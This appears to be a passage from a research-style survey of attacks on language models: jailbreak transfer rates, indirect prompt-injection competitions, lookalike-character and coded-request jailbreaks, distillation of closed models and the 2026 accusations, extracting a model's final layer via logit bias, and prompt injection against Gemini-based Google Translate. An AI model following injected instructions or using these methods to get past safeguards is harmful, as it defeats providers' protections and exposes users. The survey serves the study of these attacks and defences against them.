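Attacks found by newer search methods transfer better. *JailBound* (2026) reports that attacks prepared on an open Qwen model succeeded 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. On GPT-4o the rate was 36.3%, more than twice the best transfer result in Luo and Han's test. The two studies used different methods, and the newer figures may include some requests the models would have answered anyway. The figures still show that attacks transfer to models released after 2023.

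In *JailBound*, the attacks fitted most aggressively to the source model transferred less well to all nine closed models. Zou and colleagues had also found that their strings transferred increasingly well at first, then worse as the search continued, probably because the search had begun to exploit quirks of the source models.

Attackers often don't need transfer because they can test attacks directly on the product. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition to attack AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. It reports success rates near 100% across a range of models.

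A later competition found much lower rates per attempt. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attempts to control agents through instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages. Success ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 0.5% is a problem if attackers can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be

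1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

Real attempts aren't independent, since some scenarios and attackers succeed much more often than others. But the number of successes on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

The competition also gives mixed evidence on transfer. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 successful attacks on an open Qwen model, none of which worked on any closed model. They may have chosen those attacks for release because they didn't transfer, so this result isn't a transfer rate. Some general strategies worked across several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Participants could adapt an approach from one model to the next, so some of this success may be due to human effort.

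### What detailed outputs reveal

Detailed outputs help attackers, as the work on Perspective suggested, but withholding them has given limited protection. Attacks on text classifiers, such as those in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025), still use scores to choose which words to change, as TextBugger did in 2018.

A language model can reveal much more than a single score. Before writing each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some services return the highest of these probabilities along with the text. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 99% chance of starting its reply with a refusal, and an alteration to the request lowers this to 90%. A user who sees only the text will probably get a refusal both times and won't learn that the alteration had any effect. If the service also returns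 the probabilities, the user can see that the chance of a different reply has risen from 1% to 10%, then keep the alteration and build on it.

Some companies therefore expose less information that attackers could use. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) lists Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude among the closed models that did not return token probabilities. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes text-only access as increasingly common and cites Anthropic as a provider that deliberately limits what its API exposes.

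An outsider can still estimate the missing probabilities by sending the same text many times. If a particular token comes next in k of m replies, then

estimated probability = k / m

For a token with a true probability of 10%, 100 replies give an estimate that is typically off by about 3 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell 10% from 1%, but a single query would have been enough if the service had returned probabilities. Sampling is much less useful for rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 replies, so an attacker would probably miss a rise from 0.01% to 0.1%. Withholding probabilities therefore slows an attack and hides its early progress.

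Withholding token probabilities also makes legitimate work harder. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* uses these probabilities to test whether a particular model wrote a text, and has to sample the model repeatedly when a company doesn't provide them.

Attackers can also get feedback from the text itself. Zhang and colleagues found that text-only replies from Claude and GPT models gave enough information to guide attacks on image recognition, safeguards and agents, and that more capable models tended to give more reliable feedback. Luo and Han's attackers also saw only text, but got answers to 98% of requests from GPT-4o and 60% from Claude Sonnet 4. This fits earlier work by Boucher and colleagues, whose attack succeeded almost as often without a model's probabilities as with them.

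### Why language models can read misspellings

Ordinary misspellings no longer cause the kind of failure that Hosseini and colleagues found in 2017, partly because most language models use word pieces and so no longer discard unfamiliar spellings. Unusual characters still cause errors.

Training also helps the model interpret those pieces. It learned to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, which included many misspellings and taught it which words fit a given context. In "It's stuipd and wrong", the model can use both the letters and the surrounding words to recognize "stupid". A classifier that had replaced the word with a placeholder could use only the surrounding words, and it had learned from far less text.

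*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* describes an attempt to stop students from pasting homework into chatbots. The researchers first replaced characters in well-known textbook questions with lookalikes. ChatGPT and Gemini could still answer, even when a question was so altered that people struggled to read it. The researchers suggest that the models had memorised the questions from their training data and filled in the damaged parts.

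This ability can cause mistakes. One problem asked for a proof or a counterexample to the statement that multiplying a nonzero rational number by an irrational one always gives an irrational result, which is true. The researchers deleted the word "rational", so the first number could be any nonzero number. This made the statement false, because √2 × √2 = 2. The models put the missing word back and "proved" the original statement.

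### Where unusual characters still cause errors

The researchers exploited this habit by changing a detail in a textbook question and writing the new detail with a lookalike character that the models did not recognise. In a puzzle about measuring water, they replaced an 8-gallon jug with a 6-gallon one and used an unusual character for the 6. Gemini solved the familiar 8-gallon version instead. A person would read the character as a 6 and could solve the puzzle in three steps that don't work with 8 gallons.

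The researchers report that they eventually misled both chatbots on all 69 questions they tested. ChatGPT took an average of 1.5 attempts and Gemini 1.7, with about three altered characters per attempt. The minimum was zero, so rewording alone seems to have been enough in some cases. Because they kept trying until they succeeded, the result shows that they could find a misleading version of each question, not that a typical odd character causes a wrong answer.

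Altering more characters sometimes helped the model. When the researchers replaced every numerator 1 in a series of fractions with the same lookalike for 7, ChatGPT read the symbol as π throughout and solved the problem consistently. When they replaced only the first, it said that some symbols had not displayed properly, substituted the expected 1, and solved the textbook version.

Unusual characters can also get harmful requests past a model's safeguards. In *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, Sarabamoun (2025) tested seven open models with more than 2,800 altered requests. These contained invisible or lookalike characters, had rearranged or broken-up words, or were written in a simple code. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

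| Model | Invisible and special characters | Lookalikes | Rearranged text | Coded text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20 | 4% | 10% | 32% | 28% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8 | 28% | 26% | 66% | 40% | 40.0% |
| Phi-3 3.8 | 52% | 42% | 44% | 94% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32 | 56% | 56% | 72% | 72% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7 | 84% | 80% | 70% | 78% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14 | 82% | 86% | 86% | 60% | 78.5% |
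| Mistral 7 | 76% | 92% | 84% | 90% | 85.5% |

Larger models were not always safer. The DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights resisted the attacks much better than those with 14 and 32 billion. Sarabamoun attributes the differences mainly to design and training, but the companies trained these models in different ways, so the test can't show which choices mattered.

The percentages are less certain than the study's narrow margins of error suggest, because all the attempts were variations on just ten requests and the study appears to treat each attempt as independent. A weakly protected model may also have answered some of these requests without any alteration, so Mistral's 85.5% is not a reliable measure of how much the characters contributed.

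A coded request succeeds when a language model works out what it means and then fails to refuse, whereas the misspelled insults sent to Perspective worked by hiding their meaning from the model. Making a language model better at reading disguised text won't stop coded requests alone, and may help attackers by increasing the kinds of disguise it can understand. The safeguards have to recognise a harmful request in every form that the model can understand.

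## Did copying carry over to closed language models?

Copying also worked on closed language models, but someone who saves their answers gets less than someone who saves a translation API's. Training another model on the answers can teach it particular skills but not the broad knowledge behind them, so the result depends heavily on how good that model already was.

### Style without ability

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims. Eric Wallace and Dawn Song, who both worked on the paper, had copied the commercial translators three years earlier.

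"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" took most of its training data from ChatGPT answers that people had already posted on the web. It used about 50,000 conversations from a sharing website, plus answers from a research collection and public chat servers. It then trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of this material.

In a blind comparison of answers to 255 prompts, paid workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, programming and factual recall, the copies did no better than the same models had before they were trained on ChatGPT's answers, and sometimes did worse. Training on more of those answers didn't help, but starting from a larger model did.

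The workers had mostly judged the answers on style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the copy also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the untrained model. Training the model to copy ChatGPT also raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. In one example, a copy explained a machine-learning method in ChatGPT's usual format, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

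Copying a single task worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers modelled on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

| Training data | 7-billion-weight model | 13-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT answers | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the larger copy closed 7 of the 11 points that had separated them. Some of that gain may come from format. An answer counts only if it matches the expected one exactly, and the 6,000 examples taught the copy to reply in a few words. Copies trained on the general conversations learned to write at length, which may explain why they lost points.

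### Why translation was easier to copy

The copied translators learned from about 4.5 million sentences. At 25 words each, that is roughly 110 million words, about as much text as Gudibande and colleagues used. It was enough for a translator because the same words and grammar recur. A rule of German word order appears in thousands of sentences, and a copy that has learned it can apply it to new ones. This doesn't work for facts, because knowing who sang one song doesn't help a model work out who sang another.

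Most of a translation company's advantage is in its training data, which its translations partly reveal. ChatGPT also depended on a base model, which is trained on an enormous amount of text before being taught to hold a conversation, and OpenAI's was much stronger than any open one. Gudibande and colleagues put the imitation data at about a thousandth of what a base model learns from. They argue that so little extra training mainly teaches a model how to use what it has already learned. If ChatGPT's answers contain facts the model hasn't learned, training on them may teach it to guess.

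### Stronger students

This explanation implies that copying should work better when the copier has a good base model. Gudibande and colleagues expected that two companies with equally good base models could easily imitate each other's behaviour. Base models from outside the leading American companies have improved a great deal since then.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that training on American models' outputs had spread from academic experiments to industry (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used a cheaper OpenAI model to translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which has more than five times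 as many weights as the largest copy from 2023.

Copiers now also ask for reasoning and grades, as well as answers. The final answer to a maths problem may be one number, but the working can run to hundreds of tokens, and the student can learn from each of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests from the Chinese company DeepSeek that asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Other requests asked Claude to grade answers. A developer can use such grades for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the highly graded ones more likely. The student then learns from its own attempts instead of repeating the teacher's words, so it is no longer obviously limited by the teacher's best answer.

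Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The 2023 copies of ChatGPT did pick up some of its caution, and their answers scored as less toxic on Perspective, the researchers' toxicity measure. But those copies were trained on general conversations, which include refusals. A copy trained only on programming answers would have few refusals to learn from. Even a model that has learned to refuse by imitation can be easy to attack, as Meade and colleagues found when they trained one on Llama 2's answers.

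### Recovering part of the model itself

All of these copies imitate a model's behaviour but have different weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered some of the actual weights of OpenAI's models through the API.

They targeted the last layer. Just before choosing a token, a language model has a row of h numbers that summarises the text so far. The last layer turns it into a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

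scores = W × row

W is a table of l × h weights. The attack works because h is much smaller than l. Take a toy model with h = 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, in which the third token's score is always the sum of the other two. Three prompts might produce these scores:

| Prompt | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 11 |

The scores for C are twice those for A plus those for B. Once an outsider has two independent sets of scores, every further set is a mixture of them, so the outsider can tell that h is 2. In a real model, the outsider needs slightly more than h prompts. The outsider can also recover W from the same scores, but with its columns mixed together in a way the outsider can't undo.

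OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of only the five most likely tokens. But its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to stop the model using a word. The researchers raised the scores of four tokens at a time, enough to put them in the top five with a fixed reference token. They could then work out each token's original score relative to the reference and move on to the next four.

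| OpenAI model | Width (h) | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the test, confirmed that all five widths were right, and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers recovered the full layer only for ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards.

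A single layer is far from a working copy of a model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model that Carlini and colleagues also tested, the last layer has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, about 0.4% of the total. They saw no obvious way to extract the layer before it.

Google's PaLM 2 had the same weakness, and both companies changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the log probabilities would not have stopped it, because an attacker can use logit bias alone, adjusting a token's score until the model just begins to choose it. The researchers' best version of this method took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when the API returned log probabilities. Their suggested fixes included replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens and refusing requests that use both logit bias and log probabilities.

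### The accusations of 2026

Copying by imitation has caused a much larger dispute. According to Lawfare, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that Chinese companies were collecting their models' outputs in coordinated campaigns. Anthropic has published the most figures.

| Company accused | Period or date of report | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts Anthropic called fraudulent |
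|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million | |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | More than 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |

The February figures come from Anthropic. The first Alibaba figure comes from a letter to US lawmakers that Lawfare describes, and the second comes from the Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they shouldn't be added together.

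Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, clues in their infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It also says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. Outsiders can't check these claims without Anthropic's records.

The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much training data a company obtained. According to the US agencies' advisory described below, MiniMax also used Claude to write and review its own software, and those exchanges may have been unrelated to training. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) mentions campaigns that silently passed customers' requests on to Claude. Such an exchange could serve a customer, produce a training example, or both.

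On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

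Some of the advisory's dates conflict. The agencies say that DeepSeek used American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and the agencies date R1's release to early 2025. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so.

### The reply, and the dispute over the gap

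China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and said China's progress came from its own technological strength. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) also reports that four of the accused companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not immediately reply to requests for comment.

Chinese officials had taken a more conciliatory line in private. According to a US official quoted by AsiaOne, at a meeting in Chengdu in July they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, also called the technique widely used. He described Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba as an attempt to "kick away the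 ladder", in the words of *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

Distillation is legal, and even Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that AI companies routinely apply to their own models. Anthropic objects to fake accounts, access from countries where it doesn't sell Claude, and the use of Claude's outputs to build competitors. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) points out that American developers borrow from China too. They build products on models that Chinese developers have released for others to use, so this supports the point that borrowing is normal but doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts.

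Sources also disagree about how much distillation has achieved. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both accounts are anonymous, and the people who gave them probably have an interest in the answer. Anthropic also has an interest, because it supports limits on selling advanced chips to China and argues that distillation makes Chinese progress under those limits look more independent than it is.

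The 2023 experiments suggest that neither explanation is enough on its own. A weak base model gained little from ChatGPT's answers, so a company that gains a lot must already have built a strong base model. Measuring how much the American models' answers contributed would require training the same model with and without them, and only the companies that trained the models have the data to do that.

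### Defences then and now

Altering the outputs is the defence that follows most directly from the early ones. Wallace and colleagues proposed giving every customer translations chosen to mislead a copier, which lowered the service's own quality. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues still considered the drawbacks of the available methods too great for practical use. The NSA, CISA and FBI now recommend subtly altering answers only for suspected copiers. This spares most customers, but anyone wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also say that the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they receive to detect such countermeasures.

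Watermarks could in principle help settle disputes like these, since a company can test any publicly available rival model for them. But the company can't tell from a watermark how the rival got the outputs. Gudibande and colleagues trained their copies on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, and a model trained on web pages might pick up a watermark in the same way. Anthropic's published case against the three companies relies on account records.

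Those records show patterns that aren't visible in a single query. Anthropic describes variations of one innocent-looking request, for a careful data analysis, arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It has built classifiers to recognise such patterns and shares what it finds with other AI companies and cloud providers. The NSA, CISA and FBI also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

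Copiers respond by spreading their requests across many accounts. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. The first Alibaba campaign in the table averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily exceed. At the later peak, the average was around 850, which should be much easier to notice.

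Hiding a model's reasoning is the modern counterpart of hiding its probabilities. Both withhold detailed output that makes copying more efficient. According to Anthropic, Moonshot tried to get around this by extracting and reconstructing Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic now tries to detect such requests. A reconstruction may differ from the steps the model actually took, but it can still be useful for training if the reconstructed steps are correct.

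Contracts are the weakest barrier in practice. OpenAI restricts using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. The companies can close an account that breaks these terms, but a copier who buys access through a reseller can open another.

### Do copies help to attack the original?

Copying Google's translation service roughly doubled the rate at which attacks transferred. The evidence that copying also helps against closed language models is weaker. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why Zou and colleagues' attacks worked so well on GPT-3.5, but they had no version of Vicuna trained on other answers for comparison. Angell and colleagues did compare models before and after such training, but they attacked only open models.

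The stolen layer might also be useful to an attacker, but Carlini and colleagues left that question to future research.

If the accusations of 2026 are true, some open Chinese models are partial copies of Claude and GPT, and anyone can compute their gradients. But copying may not be the main influence on whether attacks carry over, judging by the *JailBound* tests. Attacks prepared on an open Qwen model worked less often on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 than on Gemini 3 Pro. The US agencies list Claude and GPT-5 among the models that Alibaba copied for its own models, but not Gemini. If copying were the main influence, Gemini should have been the hardest of the three to attack. However, Claude may have better safeguards, and the Qwen model in the test may predate the alleged copying.

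## What changed when a translation service became a language model?

In February 2026, users attacked Google Translate without needing a copy of it. They typed a question in another language and, below it, a request in plain English, and the service sometimes answered the question instead of only translating it. Google had recently added a mode built on Gemini, the family of language models behind its chatbot.

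### From translator to language model

Li reported in *Google Translate adding model picker for 'Advanced' or 'Fast' translations* that some iPhone users could choose between two modes, with Advanced as the default. In *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations*, Engadget tested both on a line from Molière in which a character calls a poem fit for the toilet. Fast mode produced "he's fit for the closet", while Advanced mode, which uses Gemini, got the meaning right. In *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, published on 12 December 2025, Yao announced Gemini translations between English and nearly 20 languages for users in the United States and India. Users could still switch to an older mode called Classic.

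An ordinary neural translator learns from pairs of sentences. If its training data include "Please answer the question", they pair it with the same request in another language, so the translator is never trained to output an answer. A language model has learned many tasks and uses the text to determine which one to perform. To make it translate, a developer typically puts an instruction such as "Translate this into English" before the customer's text, and the model receives both as one series of tokens. If the customer's text also contains an instruction, the model may follow that one instead, which is called prompt injection.

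Outsiders don't know which Gemini model Google used or how Google adapted it for translation.

### The consciousness question

A Tumblr user called Argumate typed "Do you think you are conscious?" into Google Translate in Chinese, followed by a line in English asking for an answer in parentheses. The service translated the question into English but replaced the second line with "(Yes)". A correct translation would have left that line unchanged, since it was already in English.

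*Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication on 7 February 2026. The tester used Firefox on a Windows computer, with the connection routed through Chicago. The service answered the consciousness question about half the time. It also answered all of Argumate's other questions except one asking for an opinion about Google's founders, which it refused to answer.

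| Feature | Worked | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic or French into English | English into other languages |
| Language of the instruction | English | French, German, Japanese |
| Position of the instruction | On a new line | On the same line as the question |
| Wording | Argumate's | Paraphrases |

The post doesn't give the number of times the tester tried each variation, so some of the failures could be bad luck. An attack that works half the time will fail four times in a row about 6% of the time.

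Other users got mixed results over the next few days. One could reproduce the fault only when the service detected the source language automatically, and another couldn't reproduce it in any mode on 10 February. A third got "(Yes)" in desktop Firefox, but when the browser identified itself as a phone, the service returned the English instruction. Google was probably sending different visitors to different models.

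The fault seems to have affected only the Gemini mode. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) and Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* both reported that switching to Classic mode avoided it. In *Google Translate PWNED*, Haines had no Advanced option and got a normal translation when he tried a similar attack on Japanese text.

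The LessWrong post suggests that the model claims to be conscious unless a company trains it not to, but the answers are poor evidence for this. When other users asked more questions, the model said it was happy and also that it was sad. It claimed to be a teacher and to speak no French, and it described its hair as "[insert hair color here]". One commenter concluded that it was inventing examples of how somebody might reply. Its statement that it was a large language model trained by Google is more believable, but only because Google had already announced the change. According to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, it also claimed to be Gemini 1.5 Pro, but that claim is not reliable.

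### Google's response

Android Authority reported on 9 February that Google had not commented publicly. The LessWrong tester decided against reporting the fault to Google because the company's bug bounty, which pays people who find security flaws, excludes prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying a reward program isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google still encourages people to report such issues through its products. It does pay for attacks that change a victim's account or leak private data, but making a translator answer a question does neither.

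Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* (2026) reports that on 26 February Google announced more Gemini features that made the service more like an assistant. The Gemini mode has also reached more users. In September, 石井 (2026) reported in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】*, a post on a Japanese technology blog, that Android users in Japan could now choose between Advanced and Classic.

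It is unclear whether the fault persists. Google doesn't appear to have announced a fix, and nobody seems to have published a new test since February. A single failed attempt would not show that the fault is gone, since the attack failed for many people even then.

### A controlled test

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) had studied the same weakness in other models two years earlier, in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*. They started with 817 English questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models answer truthfully. They translated the questions into German, French, Romanian and Russian with a model trained only to translate, and removed bad translations by hand. They then asked language models to translate the questions, with and without a sentence before each question that told the model to answer it instead.

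They wanted to know whether larger models resisted the attack better.

| Models | Number of weights | Effect of size under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and InstructGPT | 350 million to 175 billion | From English into German and French, the largest did much worse than the middle sizes |
| T5 and FLAN-T5 | 61 million to 3 billion | No clear trend |
| Llama 2, given no example | 7 to 70 billion | Into English, larger models did worse |
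| Llama 2, given one example translation | 7 to 70 billion | Larger models did better, or the middle size did slightly worse |
| Llama 2-chat | 7 to 70 billion | The middle size did worst |

A larger model is usually better at following instructions, including ones it should translate instead. But two later OpenAI models, which the researchers treat as the same size as the largest GPT-3, resisted the attack much better, possibly because they were trained on computer code. For Llama 2, a single example of a correct translation was enough to keep larger models from doing worse than smaller ones. The study shows that greater size doesn't guarantee resistance, but it tested only three or four sizes in each family and one form of attack, so it can't establish a general rule.

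The models also did worse when the question and the added instruction were in English. Averaged over the models tested, the success rate under attack fell from 90% to 63% for German into English, and from 73% to 49% for English into German. The two averages aren't fully comparable, because the T5 and FLAN-T5 models translated only from English. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that a question is more distracting in the language a model knows best. That could help explain why only English instructions worked on Google Translate, but not why the attack on Google Translate failed when the source text was English.

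Smaller models can make the same mistake without an attacker. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) tested translation models with instructions about the intended audience, which improved the translations of models with 12 to 31 billion weights. With the same instructions, a model with 4 billion weights more often used the wrong language or failed to translate at all, sometimes because it answered a question in the text. Its failure rate rose from 2.4–7.5%, depending on the language, to 4.8–45.5%, apparently because it struggled to handle the extra information. After further training on Ukrainian alone, its failure rate on Javanese fell from 45.5% to 7.6%.

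### Why BLEU misses the failure

Sun and Miceli-Barone could not rely on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. They give this example:

| Text | Sentence | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | "What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive?" | – |
| Answer | "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive." | 39 |
| Good translation | "What are some films still banned in Australia for offensiveness?" | 23 |

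The answer ends with the same six words as the reference, while the good translation shares at most five words in a row with it ("still banned in Australia for"). BLEU doesn't measure whether the sentence is still a question. The formula given earlier puts the two sentences much closer together but still ranks the answer higher, at 45 to the translation's 44 if punctuation marks count as words.

The researchers instead counted how many outputs ended with a question mark, since every correct translation would. This measure is also crude. The researchers read the outputs and found that some Llama 2 models scored well by repeating the English question without translating it. Some T5 models scored badly because they produced only blank spaces, not because they followed the instruction.

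### Commercial translators before the change

A follow-up paper, *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024), tested systems entered in that year's main translation competition, along with four anonymous commercial services. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, judged whether each output was a translation or an answer, and the table gives the share it judged to be answers. The direct attack told the system to answer instead of translating, while the task switch imitated a finished translation and then set a new task.

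| Systems | No attack | Direct attack | Task switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 6% | 46% | 39% |
| Language models adapted for translation | 6% | 26% | 31% |
| Commercial online translators | 7% | 14% | 32% |

The commercial services resisted the direct attack best, but had little or no advantage against the task switch. Results from tests without an attack suggest that the judge sometimes mistook a translation for an answer, so the true rates may be somewhat lower. The services' designs were unknown, but training only on translation would explain their resistance to the direct attack.

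Developers can tell a model to ignore instructions in the text it translates. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) includes such a warning in a prompt for translating texts that are themselves instructions. The warning may help, but it is also an instruction, which the model has to rank above those in the text.

### Perturbations and instructions

The 2026 attack on Google Translate differed from the 2020 attacks in nearly every practical respect.

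| | Altered text, 2020 | Added instruction, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | Training a translator and running a gradient search | Typing a sentence |
| Copy of the service | Helpful but not essential | Unnecessary |
| Readability | Ordinary sentences with small changes, or nonsense | Ordinary sentences |
| Result | A chosen mistranslation, or a threat from nonsense | An answer from the language model |

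Someone still had to find wording that worked, but after that anyone could copy it. If the wording worked half the time, three independent tries would give an 88% chance of at least one answer.

The attacker's gain is less obvious. In the published tests, people attacked their own translations and received answers that a free chatbot would have given them. An attacker gains more if the translator has weaker safeguards than the chatbot. The Decoder reports that a user known as Pliny the Liberator got the translator to produce instructions for making drugs and malware.

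The 2020 attacks could deceive someone other than the attacker, such as a reader who relied on the German translation of an altered English sentence. An added instruction might do this too if an attacker placed it in a web page that visitors translate. The LessWrong post raises this possibility but does not test it. Anyone who could read the original would see the instruction, unless the attacker hid it from view.

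The earlier attack closest to the Google instruction is the phrase that made Bing's translator drop whatever followed it. In both cases, an outsider added text that changed how the service handled other text in the input, and the added text usually disappeared from the translation. Both additions worked with many different sentences. The Bing phrase affected the text after it, while the Google instruction referred to the question before it.

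The two attacks differ mainly in why they worked. A person would see no command in the phrase used against Bing. A search had found it by exploiting the model's errors, and a model that read the phrase correctly would have translated the rest of the sentence. The instruction to Google Translate was a plain command, which the model read correctly but followed, whereas a human translator would have recognised it as part of the text. Training a model to read more accurately should therefore help against the Bing attack, but it won't by itself stop the Google one.

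The failed paraphrases suggest that understanding the request was not enough, because rewording it should then have made little difference. Argumate's wording may have resembled something in the model's training, so the attack may also have depended on a quirk that retraining could remove. Other requests could still work on a retrained model, because it would still understand them.
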